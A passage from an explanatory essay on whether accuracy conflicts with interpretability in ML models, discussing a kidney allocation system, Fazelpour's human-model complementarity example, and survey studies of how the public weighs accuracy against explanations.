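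One assumption is that predictive accuracy measures what people care about. A well-known health care algorithm used patients' medical spending as a proxy for their need for care. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could get better at predicting spending and still serve those patients badly.

The kidney study has a similar problem, because a model is scored on how well it predicts whether people accepted or declined kidneys in the past, even if some of their reasons were outdated. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the system's rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight would skip the usual order for certain kidneys with high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, but recent studies suggest that such kidneys can work well after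 a transplant. No clinicians have confirmed the agent's advice, but if it is right, correcting the rule could improve decisions while lowering the system's measured accuracy.

Another assumption is that the most accurate model will produce the most accurate decisions. Fazelpour gives an example with two equally common types of case, such as two types of patient. Someone assigns each type to whichever partner handles it better. The numbers are average losses, so lower is better.

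| | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Doctor | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Doctor with model A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Doctor with model B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Model B is worse than model A on its own, but it makes the better partner because it is better on the cases where the doctor is weak. This example depends on someone knowing which cases to give to the doctor and which to the model, and model B need not be the readable one. Readability would help if it let the doctor see where the model fails, but the apartment-price experiments give little reason to expect that without further support.

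Fazelpour also points out that models change after people start using them. An update can raise average accuracy and still introduce errors in cases where users have learned to rely on the model. A slightly less accurate update that keeps the model's behaviour familiar may therefore lead to better decisions. Following Rudin, he adds that a readable model may make it easier to find faults in the data and improve later versions. A comparison on one fixed dataset would miss both effects.

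He accepts that real conflicts remain. His objection also applies to interpretability scores, since a model can be simple without providing the benefits people wanted from simplicity. He cites a 2019 study by Lu and colleagues in which people lost trust in predictions after seeing that a simple decision tree had made them.

### How people weigh accuracy against interpretability

When a real tradeoff remains, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Nussberger and colleagues (2022), in *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,475 members of the public about this in seven studies. Participants valued interpretability in many uses of AI, and considered it more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first under those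 same conditions.

The participants in Kim and colleagues' 2022 study of image classifiers seemed to have the opposite preference. When the risk was high, they wanted a larger gain in accuracy before giving up explanations. The two results may be compatible, because the two groups answered different questions. A person can want a very accurate model for a high-stakes decision and still want a large gain in accuracy before giving up its explanation.

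Both studies recorded what people said they would choose, but participants didn't have to live with the consequences. Kim and colleagues' participants would have given up several percentage points of accuracy to keep the explanations, while the readable kidney system lost 1.4 points and the five-neighbour version of TabICL lost 1.6. By that standard, many people would accept the losses that researchers have measured on tabular data. They might answer differently if told that the kidney system's loss amounted to 159 organs.
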